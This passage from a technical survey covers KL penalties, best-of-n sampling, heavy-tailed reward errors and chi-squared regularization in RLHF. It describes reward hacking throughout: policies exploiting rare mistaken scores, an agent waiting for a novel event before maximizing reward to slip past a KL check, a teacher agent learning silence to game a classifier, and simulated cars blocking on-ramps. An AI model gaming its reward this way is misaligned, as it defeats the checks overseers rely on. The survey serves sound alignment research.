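Two months later Mroueh gave a version for finite n that drops the assumptions about tokens and requires only that rewards have upper and lower limits. But the bound is too loose to be very useful. A larger KL budget requires a weaker penalty, and the bound grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. For n = 100 the bound is always at least about 57 nats, which is too large to show that the two policies are similar.

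In June and July 2024, three groups published a more direct answer. All three wanted to train a model to imitate best-of-n, so that users could get the benefit from a single sample. The key step takes one line. For an answer of rank u, the density ratio of best-of-n is

$$n\,u^{n-1} = n\,e^{(n-1)\log u}$$

This has the form of the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n−1). Best-of-n is therefore the solution to an RLHF problem in which the logarithm of the answer's rank replaces the reward model's score. This holds for any n and for answers of any length.

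*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024), the first of the three papers, derives the policy that most often outscores the base policy for a given KL divergence. This policy multiplies base probabilities by e^(cu) for some constant c, and best-of-n comes within one percentage point of its win rate. The gap is widest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7 percent of the time and the optimal policy about 67.6 percent. These results apply only to win rates measured by the same score used for selection. The experiments treated an existing reward model as the ground truth, so they did not test what happens when that score is wrong.

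Amini, Vieira and colleagues (*Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, 2024) and Sessa and colleagues both trained a model to match the best-of-n distribution directly. Amini and colleagues derived the log-rank reward as part of a lower bound on their training objective, while Sessa and colleagues stated the equivalence exactly. Both noted that the result depends only on how answers rank. As with a quantilizer, raising a harmful answer's score from 10 to 20 makes no difference if it already ranked at the top. Sessa and colleagues conjectured that this makes the method more resistant to reward hacking, and the cap on the density ratio supports the conjecture when n is small.

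The three training methods also differ. Gui and colleagues train on the best and worst of n answers. Amini and colleagues minimize the KL divergence from the trained model to best-of-n, while Sessa and colleagues minimize a mixture of the divergences in both directions and work in rounds. Taking the best of two samples from a best-of-2 policy gives best-of-4, so ten rounds give best-of-1,024 with only a few samples at a time. But the cap on the density ratio doubles with every round, which carries the same danger as resetting the reference for a KL penalty. Google DeepMind used a version of Sessa and colleagues' method to train several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1.

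These papers also gave more evidence that KL divergence does not capture some changes people would notice. When Gui and colleagues tuned two rival training methods to reach similar win rates, the average answer nearly doubled in length, but the KL divergence did not reflect this.

### Which results were simultaneous?

Sessa and colleagues describe both other papers as concurrent and call Amini and colleagues' formalization identical to their own. Amini and colleagues also describe Gui and colleagues' work as concurrent. The three papers appeared at most two months apart and used three different training methods, so this looks like a true multiple in Merton's sense. The papers came soon after Beirami and colleagues had worked out the best-of-n distribution, which fits the idea that several people make a discovery at once when it lies close to existing knowledge.

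One part was not simultaneous. Amini and colleagues and Sessa and colleagues each prove a formula for the exact probability of an answer under best-of-n, allowing for repeated draws. Beirami and colleagues had already published it in January. If F(y) is the probability that the base policy gives a lower-scoring answer than y,

$$\pi_n(y) = \left(F(y) + \pi_0(y)\right)^n - F(y)^n$$

The best draw is y exactly when no draw scores higher than y and at least one draw is y. Amini and colleagues give the same formula with the first term multiplied out, and Sessa and colleagues give it in factored form. Both papers restate an earlier result on this point.

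Faria and Smith's claim of novelty in April 2025 is harder to defend. They showed that best-of-n roughly matches the optimal policy under a KL penalty and described this as "not noted in past literature to our knowledge", but Yang and colleagues had proved a version of it a year earlier. Faria and Smith did add an explicit conversion between n and the penalty coefficient β for approximately normal rewards. With a reward standard deviation of 1, best-of-100 corresponds to β of about 0.42.

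Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, removed the least realistic assumption from the theorem of Yang and colleagues, that each token is independent of the ones before it. They also gave the first proof that best-of-n and the KL-penalty solution are exactly equal for a single output only if the reward is the logarithm of its own rank, apart from a change of scale and a constant. Sessa and colleagues had shown in 2024 that such a reward makes the two equal.

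### Soft best-of-n

Plain best-of-n samples from a distribution that shifts as n grows, toward always giving the highest-scoring answer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces a variant that picks one of the model's n answers at random, with probability proportional to e^(U/β), where U is the proxy score. Setting β close to zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large β gives the base policy. Statisticians have long used the same procedure, called importance resampling, to sample from distributions they can't draw from directly.

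For a fixed β, soft best-of-n approaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty of that strength. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)$$

A matching lower bound shows that the error can't in general shrink faster than 1/n. To guarantee a divergence of 0.01 nats, developers need about 140 samples for β = 0.5, but 550,000 for β = 0.1. A related method picks the number of samples at random from a Poisson distribution, then keeps the best sample. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), this method comes very close to the same optimal policy.

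Jiao, Chen and Li (September 2025) proved in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* that soft best-of-n approaches the RLHF solution as n grows. They cite the May paper for the method, but their theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it adds nothing to the earlier one on this point. Their contribution is to connect the method to other kinds of training and to image-generating models.

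Getting closer to the RLHF solution is not always an advantage. Soft best-of-n returns one of the n answers it has drawn, so its density ratio is also at most n, but the policy it approaches has no such limit. In the earlier example of a harmful answer with a base probability of 0.1 percent and a mistaken score of 10, the optimal policy for β = 1 gave that answer 89 percent of the time.

| n | Harmful answer, best-of-n | Harmful answer, soft best-of-n with β = 1 |
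|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 88% |

With few samples, soft best-of-n rarely returns the harmful answer, mainly because that answer is seldom drawn. More samples bring soft best-of-n closer to its target distribution, which in this case gives the harmful answer too much probability.

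## Proofs that a KL penalty can fail

A policy can make a rare harmful output more likely with only a small KL penalty, as in the earlier example where the output had a mistaken score of 10. Kwa and colleagues studied the case where mistaken scores have no upper limit. They proved that if very large errors are common enough, a policy can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base policy, while its true value stays at the base policy's level. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

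### Heavy and light tails

"Common enough" has an exact meaning here. The tail of a distribution, written F̄(t), is the probability that a value exceeds t. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\,\bar F(t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0$$

Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while a distribution with the tail t⁻³ is heavy-tailed. The probability of a value above 100 is one in a million with the tail t⁻³, and about 4 in 10⁴⁴ with the exponential tail e⁻ᵗ. Financial returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

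The main step of the proof changes the distribution of scores as little as possible. Let F̄ be the tail of the proxy scores under the base policy, and let μ be the average of those scores. Choose a constant c and a high threshold t. Multiply the probability of every score above t by the same factor, so that their total probability is c/t, and scale down the probabilities of all other scores so that the whole distribution still sums to 1.

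This moves a probability of c/t − F̄(t) from scores that average at most μ to scores that average more than t. The average score therefore rises by at least

$$\left(\frac{c}{t} - \bar F(t)\right)(t - \mu)$$

As t grows, this approaches c, because tF̄(t) shrinks to zero for any distribution with a finite average. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)} + \left(1-\frac{c}{t}\right)\log\frac{1-c/t}{1-\bar F(t)}$$

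The second term goes to zero because both probabilities in it approach 1. Once t is larger than c, the first term is less than (c/t) log(1/F̄(t)). With a heavy tail, log(1/F̄(t)) is eventually smaller than a·t for any positive a, so the first term is eventually smaller than a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the first term also goes to zero.

The table uses c = 10. When the tail is t⁻³ and scores start at 1, the average score rises by about 15, because scores above t average 1.5t. With the other two tails, it rises by about 10.

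| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, tail t⁻³ | KL divergence, exponential tail | KL divergence, normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats | 5,000 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10 nats | 50,000 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10 nats | 500,000 nats |

Aiming for more extreme scores reduces the KL divergence needed for the same gain in average score if the tail is heavy, but increases it if the tail is normal. The exponential tail is the boundary between these cases. If the gain c also grows slowly with t, for instance as t^0.2, the average score in the heavy-tailed case grows without limit while the KL divergence still goes to zero.

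### From scores to policies

A language model chooses tokens rather than scores, so this result about distributions does not automatically apply to it. Kwa and colleagues proved a second theorem that covers language models. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, and the reward depends only on the finished answer. A model can therefore produce any distribution over the finished answers that the base policy could produce, by setting the probability of each next token. If it multiplies the probability of every answer above the threshold by one factor and of every other answer by another, its KL divergence over whole answers equals the figure in the table.

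The average true value, meanwhile, hardly changes. At t = 100,000 the policy behaves almost exactly like the base policy 99.99 percent of the time, and a small KL divergence can only slightly change the average of a light-tailed true value. If the true value is normally distributed, Mroueh's square-root bound from the previous section limits the change to 0.07 standard deviations.

The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty also fails when the proxy is heavy-tailed. It divides by Z, the base policy's average of e^(U/β), which is then infinite for every β. No policy is optimal in this case, because another always scores better. In some sequences of better-scoring policies, the KL divergence stays near zero and the policies gain no true value. In others, the reward and the divergence both grow, and the true value may grow with them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed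 penalty is more likely to produce the second kind of sequence.

They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues sometimes did. Suppose an AI can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme the exploits are. If its KL divergence is fixed, it can make the exploits more extreme only by using them less often or by lowering the quality of its ordinary answers. They argue that once the average reward is large, lowering quality loses much less reward than exploiting the error less often. The argument is informal, but it suggests that a common practice could make the failure more likely.

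### When the penalty does work

Kwa and colleagues also proved that a KL penalty can succeed. If the true value V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and the proxy's distribution is continuous, then the true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

There is a short way to see why. The optimal policy multiplies base probabilities by

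$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$$

Since V and X are independent, the factor containing X doesn't affect the distribution of V. If the true value V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, its mean under the optimal policy is 1/β, or 10 when β = 0.1, whatever the distribution of the error X. The argument needs tails that shrink faster than every exponential, a slightly stronger condition than the theorem states, because with an exponential tail Z becomes infinite once β is small enough.

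The same division between heavy and light tails appears without any KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues considered an agent that picks at random among outputs scoring at least t. They describe it as a model of an agent that accepts anything good enough, but it is also a quantilizer whose q is the probability of reaching t. If the errors are independent and meet a condition slightly stronger than being light-tailed, the average true value grows without limit as t rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value falls back to that of the base policy. Taylor's guarantee still holds because it only limits harm. Kwa and colleagues do not cite Taylor's paper.

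They illustrated this with best-of-n sampling on invented distributions, with n up to 65,536. When the error was normal, the true value kept rising with n. When the error was heavy-tailed, it usually rose at first, then began to fall when n reached about 100 to 1,000. With the most extreme distribution, the true value never rose noticeably. Capping the density ratio at n keeps the proxy reward from growing without limit, but selection can still favour errors.

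El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same dividing line by studying how the correlation between the goal and the measure changes as the measure rises. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The heavy-tailed theorems of Kwa and colleagues describe the weak form, because the true value only returns to its starting level.

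### Why independence matters

Real errors are probably not independent of true value, and it is hard to find a weaker condition that is enough. One natural candidate is that errors average zero at every level of true value, but Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose true value V follows a standard normal distribution. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. Among outputs that score 6 or more, those with V between −1 and 1 then outnumber the rest by more than a million to one. However hard the optimizer selects, the average true value never gets far above 1. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. The correct limit is 1, but the average stays bounded either way.

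An error that depends on the true value can also cause the strong form of the law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the independence assumption and studies several ways the goal and error can be linked. In a simplified version of one example, the true value V is exponential with an average of 1, and the error for a given V is exponential with an average of 1/V, so bad outputs tend to have large errors. Outputs with an error above 99 have an average true value of only 0.01, so an optimizer that pursues the largest scores ends up far below the base policy. The error is light-tailed at any given true value but heavy-tailed across all outputs. Testing only good outputs would therefore not reveal the heavy tail.

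Dependence may also explain the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Under the positive theorem, the true value should have kept rising if their reward models had independent, light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that answers with large errors tend to have features people dislike, but they allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors. The theorems narrow down the causes of overoptimization, but nobody has settled which explanation is right.

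### Do reward models have heavy tails?

To test whether this matters in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Meta's language model Llama 7B-chat.

The Pythia scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for text written by Llama. The Llama text is the more realistic test because developers start from a language model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Overall, both models' scores appeared light-tailed, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that their errors are light-tailed too.

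Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so they also searched for inputs that score highly on Starling by changing tokens step by step to raise the score. The highest-scoring input they found scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, and had a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under Llama. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, which is too little to justify the divergence. But there were more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so a better search might find more harmful exploits.

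The researchers had to create a heavy-tailed error to see the failure in training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, treated a reward model's score as the true objective, and formed the proxy by adding a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training algorithm adjusted the penalty to keep the KL divergence near a target. At first, the model wrote reasonable text with a few extra uses of "the". Later, its text consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Clipping the reward at a maximum would have prevented this.

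An error based on counting a common word is also unusually easy to exploit, since each extra "the" raises the score. The theorem shows that dangerous policies exist, but training may not find them. With the tail t⁻³, the base policy scores above 1,000 once in a billion answers, so a training run might never sample such an answer unless smaller exploits lead toward it.

Kwa and colleagues conclude from their theorems and measurements that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far. The evidence is indirect. Light tails should help, but no theorem shows that the penalty is enough without independence, and the lack of one doesn't show that the penalty is useless. Their conclusion does fit the finding of Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty did little more than stop training early.

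They recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward where possible, though this can create a new error. A trading agent with a clipped reward, for example, can receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Light tails on ordinary text may not settle whether a reward model is heavy-tailed. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They then trained a model to attack a reward model directly with token sequences that need not be meaningful. Under a KL penalty, the resulting rewards had a noticeably heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, while a separate reward model's scores for the same answers rose and then fell. However, these rewards came from the trained policy, and the theorem of Kwa and colleagues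 concerns the base policy. The experiment shows that optimization can find extreme scores, but not that the base policy produces them often enough for the theorem to apply.

### The same result in risk management

Risk managers had found the central mathematical fact nine years earlier. They often estimate losses with a model that may be wrong, so they ask how bad the expected loss could be under any model within a fixed distance of it. If X is the loss, Q the reference model and κ the permitted distance, the problem is

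$$\max_{P:\; D(P\|Q)\,\le\,\kappa} \mathbb{E}_P[X]$$

This becomes RLHF with a limit on divergence when the proxy reward replaces the loss and the base policy replaces the reference model.

*What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) shows that when the reference model has a tail heavier than exponential, as lognormal and power-law models do, every KL ball around it, however small, contains models with an infinite average loss. An alternative model's KL divergence from the reference is essentially finite when the average of −log f under that model is finite, where f is the density of the reference model. If f is exponential, −log f grows in proportion to the loss, so the alternative must have a finite average loss. If f has a heavier tail, −log f grows more slowly than the loss, so some alternatives with an infinite average loss also meet the condition.

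The table's conclusion also follows from their argument. If a reference model has the tail t⁻³ and an alternative has the tail t⁻¹, both starting at 1, the alternative has an infinite average but a KL divergence from the reference of only 0.90 nats. A model that follows the reference 99 percent of the time and the alternative 1 percent of the time has a divergence of at most 0.009 nats, and its average is still infinite.

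Kruse and colleagues say that earlier researchers, including Glasserman and Xu in 2014, had hinted at the problem. For heavy-tailed models, Glasserman and Xu had proposed a different family of measures, called α-divergences, which penalize large density ratios more than KL divergence does. KL divergence is the limit of this family as α approaches 1, chi-squared divergence corresponds to α = 2, and the limit as α goes to infinity is a cap on the density ratio. Kruse and colleagues point out that the worst case under such a cap is conditional value at risk, which matches the quantilizer's calculation. So by 2015, one family of divergences in the finance literature connected the KL penalty to the quantilizer's cap.

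However, risk managers and chatbot developers need different things from a distance measure. A risk manager who uses a lognormal model wants to consider somewhat heavier tails, in case the model is too optimistic. Kruse and colleagues therefore found α-divergences too restrictive for such models and designed a new measure that falls between KL divergence and α-divergences. Chatbot developers don't want the chatbot to reach heavier-tailed rewards, so for them the restriction is an advantage. In a revised version of the work, *The joint impact of F-divergences and reference models* (2019), Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer also proved that no single measure in a broad class suits every reference model. Likewise, a suitable penalty for RLHF depends on how rewards are distributed under the base policy.

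The 2024 paper cites neither Kruse and colleagues nor Glasserman and Xu. Its theorem about averages in small KL balls restated known mathematics, although its definition of a heavy tail covers some distributions outside the classes that Kruse and colleagues considered. The theorem was probably an independent rediscovery, since the paper grew out of posts on an alignment forum.

The rest of Kwa and colleagues' paper goes beyond the finance result. Kruse and colleagues had only one quantity, the loss, while Kwa and colleagues split the proxy into a true value and an error, so they could ask what happens to the true value. Their positive theorem has no counterpart in the 2015 paper. They also showed that a language model can carry out the dangerous change token by token, and they measured the tails of real reward models. An infinite worst case in finance is a sign that the method is too pessimistic,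 but in RLHF it could happen, because training acts on the altered probabilities.

Researchers in risk management have continued to build on the earlier result. Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, credits previous papers with establishing when these sets contain models with infinite averages, and studies how fast worst-case estimates grow for ever rarer losses. The separation between the two literatures has continued too. To handle heavy tails, Zhang and colleagues introduced a measure based on the function

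$$f(r) = r\,\log^{1/\theta}(r + A)$$

Here r is the density ratio, A is a constant, and a smaller θ means a heavier tail. When r is large, the measure that Kruse and colleagues designed in 2015 has almost the same form for Weibull distributions, a common heavy-tailed family. Zhang and colleagues cite Kwa and colleagues but neither Kruse and colleagues nor Glasserman and Xu.

They did use their measure for new purposes. They proved a limit on how far the proxy reward can rise under a penalty from the α-divergence family, and tested such penalties in training with artificially heavy-tailed rewards. The score from a separate reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under the alternatives. However, they used the same coefficient for every penalty, and the alternative divergences are never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the improvement may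 come from a stronger penalty rather than a better choice of divergence.

### When the base policy is an imitation

Clipping the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but not the failure that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, because their proof already assumes that rewards have an upper limit. They trace the failure to the base policy, which for a language model only imitates people whom the designers trust.

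Suppose a trusted person would never reveal a password, but a model trained to imitate that person reveals it 1 percent of the time. The imitation is still good, since the person's KL divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. A policy is then trained with a KL penalty toward the imitation, and it reveals the password 10 percent of the time. Its divergence from the imitation is 0.14 nats, which looks safe, but its divergence from the person is infinite. Training the imitation keeps the person's divergence from it small, and the penalty keeps the policy's divergence from it small, but neither limits the policy's divergence from the person.

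To see whether a better imitator would solve this, Cohen and colleagues studied an ideal one that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave. It treats each hypothesis as a program, halves the program's initial weight for each extra bit of length, and updates the weights on the data by Bayes' theorem.

For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is a slightly longer program that predicts the same behaviour until some event happens for the first time and then switches to maximizing the reward. Data from before the event cannot favour either one, so their relative weight depends only on how much longer the second program is. If describing the event and the new behaviour takes 20 bits, the imitator gives the switch a probability of at least about one in a million.

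An agent trained by reinforcement learning can exploit this by waiting for the event and then behaving as the longer program predicts. Its total KL divergence from the imitator is at most the logarithm of a million, or about 14 nats, even if it maximizes its reward for the rest of its existence. Most of the divergence comes at the start. Once the agent has taken a few unusual actions, the imitator assigns a high probability to more of the same, so continuing adds almost nothing. In the general theorem, the divergence depends on the length of the programs needed to describe the event, the reward and a target level of performance, but not on how safely the people in the data behaved.

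More data helps because it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened before. But Cohen and colleagues proved that the length of the shortest description of such an event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. A safe KL limit can therefore rise only very slowly as the imitator learns.

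The theorem applies to an idealized system that nobody can build. The failure it describes is dangerous only if the agent is clever enough to find the reward-maximizing behaviour and that behaviour is harmful, for instance because the agent can take control of its own reward.

Cohen and colleagues nevertheless prefer KL divergence to a common alternative, total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability. Under a limit on total variation distance, only the actions that maximize the reward become more likely, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted person. Under a KL limit, an action that the base policy never takes at least remains impossible.

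### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, a language model, wrote the student's lines and served as the agent's base policy. The reward was a small classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive the student's replies were. The researchers found it hard to set an ordinary KL penalty because the agent either overwhelmed it or failed to learn. They instead designed the policy network to stay within a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

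With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. The agent switched from double to single spacing so that more empty replies would fit. With 10 nats, it could not make every reply empty, but it used most of its budget moving in that direction.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred each teacher.

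| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent and base model | 11% and 89% | 4% and 96% |
| 10-nat agent and base model | 15% and 85% | 29% and 71% |
| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 18% and 82% | 14% and 86% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations (10 nats) has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent exploited behaviour that was more likely in the imitation model than among real people.

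They also made conversations longer while keeping the total KL budget the same. The budget per token fell, but the share of empty replies did not, and with 20 nats it rose. The agent used part of the budget to establish the silence and then needed little more to maintain it, as the theory suggests. They advise developers to track the KL divergence over a whole conversation, since a small figure per token can hide a complete change in behaviour.

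The experiment supports the claim that an agent can move from imitation to simple, unusual behaviour while incurring only a small KL penalty. It does not show that near-optimal behaviour is usually simple, which the theorem also requires, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the evidence comes from only six runs, after they discarded a seventh in which the agent learned too little. Still, the study adds a possible explanation of overoptimization that does not require heavy tails or large rewards.

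### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a more pessimistic one that Cohen and two other researchers developed in 2022. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over hypotheses about what a person would do. The pessimistic imitator keeps only the leading hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator requests help from a person.

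Suppose three hypotheses about a customer-service worker are equally plausible.

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| Refer to a colleague | 10% | 20% | 5% | 11.7% | 5% |
| Reveal a password | 0% | 0% | 10% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 15% |

The ordinary imitator leaves a 3.3 percent chance of revealing the password, which an optimizer could increase. The pessimistic imitator rules out revealing it, because under at least one plausible hypothesis the worker would never do so.

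The proof of safety assumes that the true hypothesis is among those kept. The pessimistic imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the real person does, so a policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person. Limiting the first therefore limits the second. Designers can make it as likely as they want that the true hypothesis stays in the set, but they must keep more hypotheses to do so, which leads to more requests for help. These requests eventually become rare, because the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over infinite time.

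This gives a guarantee that an ordinary imitator lacks, but nobody knows how to compute it for a realistic system. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training several models and comparing them might be a start. They are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same hypothesis.

Staying close to what people do could also limit what an AI can achieve. On the forum page for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves. The commenter argued that a person can recognize that curing malaria is good even if the steps toward it look nothing like what that person would have done. Another reply was that extrapolating normal behaviour to new situations may be no harder than extrapolating reward. Cohen and colleagues accept part of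 the objection and aim for an AI that is moderately better than people without being catastrophic.

A later paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), aims to keep the caution without relying on imitation for every action. It describes a Bayesian agent that treats a large negative reward as possible, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, the agent believes it could lose more than it could gain from an untried scheme, so it becomes wary of trying one and can hand control to a trusted mentor.

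## Chi-squared regularization, reached from several directions

A KL penalty can allow policies that exploit rare, extreme errors, and a chi-squared penalty is larger for such policies. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers working on reinforcement learning, preference data, best-of-n sampling and robot control all proposed limiting chi-squared divergence. Their guarantees all rely on the same short inequality.

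### The inequality

As before, the proxy U is the true value V plus an error X, and r is the density ratio. Write ΔU and ΔV for the changes in the average proxy score and the average true value when the optimized policy replaces the base policy. The difference between them is the change in the average error. Because r averages 1 under the base policy, subtracting the base policy's average error μ from X changes nothing, so

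$$\Delta U - \Delta V = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[X] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[(r-1)(X-\mu)\right]$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes. For r − 1, that size is the square root of the chi-squared divergence. For X − μ, it is σ_X, the standard deviation of the error under the base policy. Therefore

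$$|\Delta U - \Delta V| \le \sigma_X \sqrt{\chi^2}$$

If the proxy's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and the chi-squared divergence is 4, a 5-point rise in the average proxy score means that the average true value rises by at least 3 points. With the same error size, the proxy gain exceeds the true gain by at most 1.33 points for the policy that raised a familiar exploit from 10 to 50 percent. For the policy that raised a one-in-a-million exploit to 5 percent, the gap can be as large as 50 points, although the KL divergence is about the same. The gap reaches 50 points when the reward model overrates only the rare exploit, by 1,000 points, and its errors then have a standard deviation of just 1 point.

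The inequality assumes only that the error has a finite variance, whereas a similar bound using the square root of KL divergence needs tails at least as light as a normal distribution's. Suppose the probability that the error exceeds t is t⁻³ for t ≥ 1, which gives a variance of 0.75. The construction of Kwa and colleagues raises the average error by about 15 with almost no KL divergence, but any policy that raises it that much must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. With a heavier tail, such as t⁻¹·⁵, the variance is infinite and the same construction drives the chi-squared divergence to zero too, so limiting that divergence no longer limits the error.

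A policy that maximizes the average proxy score minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence has the form

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{U(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The density ratio grows in proportion to the score above the threshold, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. In the earlier example, a harmful output had a base probability of 0.1 percent and a mistakenly high score, and every other output scored about 1. The table shows how often each policy would give it.

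| Mistaken score | KL penalty, β = 1 | Chi-squared penalty, β = 1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 2% | 1% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 10% | 1% |

### A correlation that breaks down

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in ordinary conditions. In *Correlated Proxies*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan build this into their definition of reward hacking. The proxy must be positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes rewards unrelated to the goal, and it allows the proxy to be badly wrong in situations the base policy rarely reaches.

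One of their examples is a simulated highway where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The proxy is average speed, which goes with shorter commutes among human drivers. When optimized for this proxy, the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Let ρ be the correlation, and let σ_U and σ_V be the standard deviations of the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

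$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta U}{\sigma_U} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, whose standard deviation is σ_U√(1 − ρ²). If ρ is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375 standard deviations. The largest true gain the theorem can guarantee at this divergence is 0.5 standard deviations when ρ is 0.8 and 0.1 when ρ is 0.2.

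The divergence here compares the states the two policies reach as well as the actions they take in each state. This matters when small changes accumulate. If an insulin controller gives a simulated patient slightly too little insulin each time, its actions barely change, but the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities alone can't in general give a guarantee like theirs. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

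To estimate the divergence in practice, they train a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each method at its best penalty strength. The figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, states and actions | Chi-squared, states and actions |
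|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −12.3 | −11.7 | −11.2 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | – | – |

Without a penalty, the trained policy hacked its reward in all five environments. In glucose control, almost all the improvement came from including states in the penalty, and very little from replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence. The choice of divergence made a large difference only in tomato watering, a small grid world. For the chatbot, the advantage of chi-squared divergence was smaller than the variation between runs with a KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strengths using the true reward, which designers usually can't observe.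 However, the chi-squared penalty worked well over a wider range of strengths, so it may be easier to set without that information.

### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

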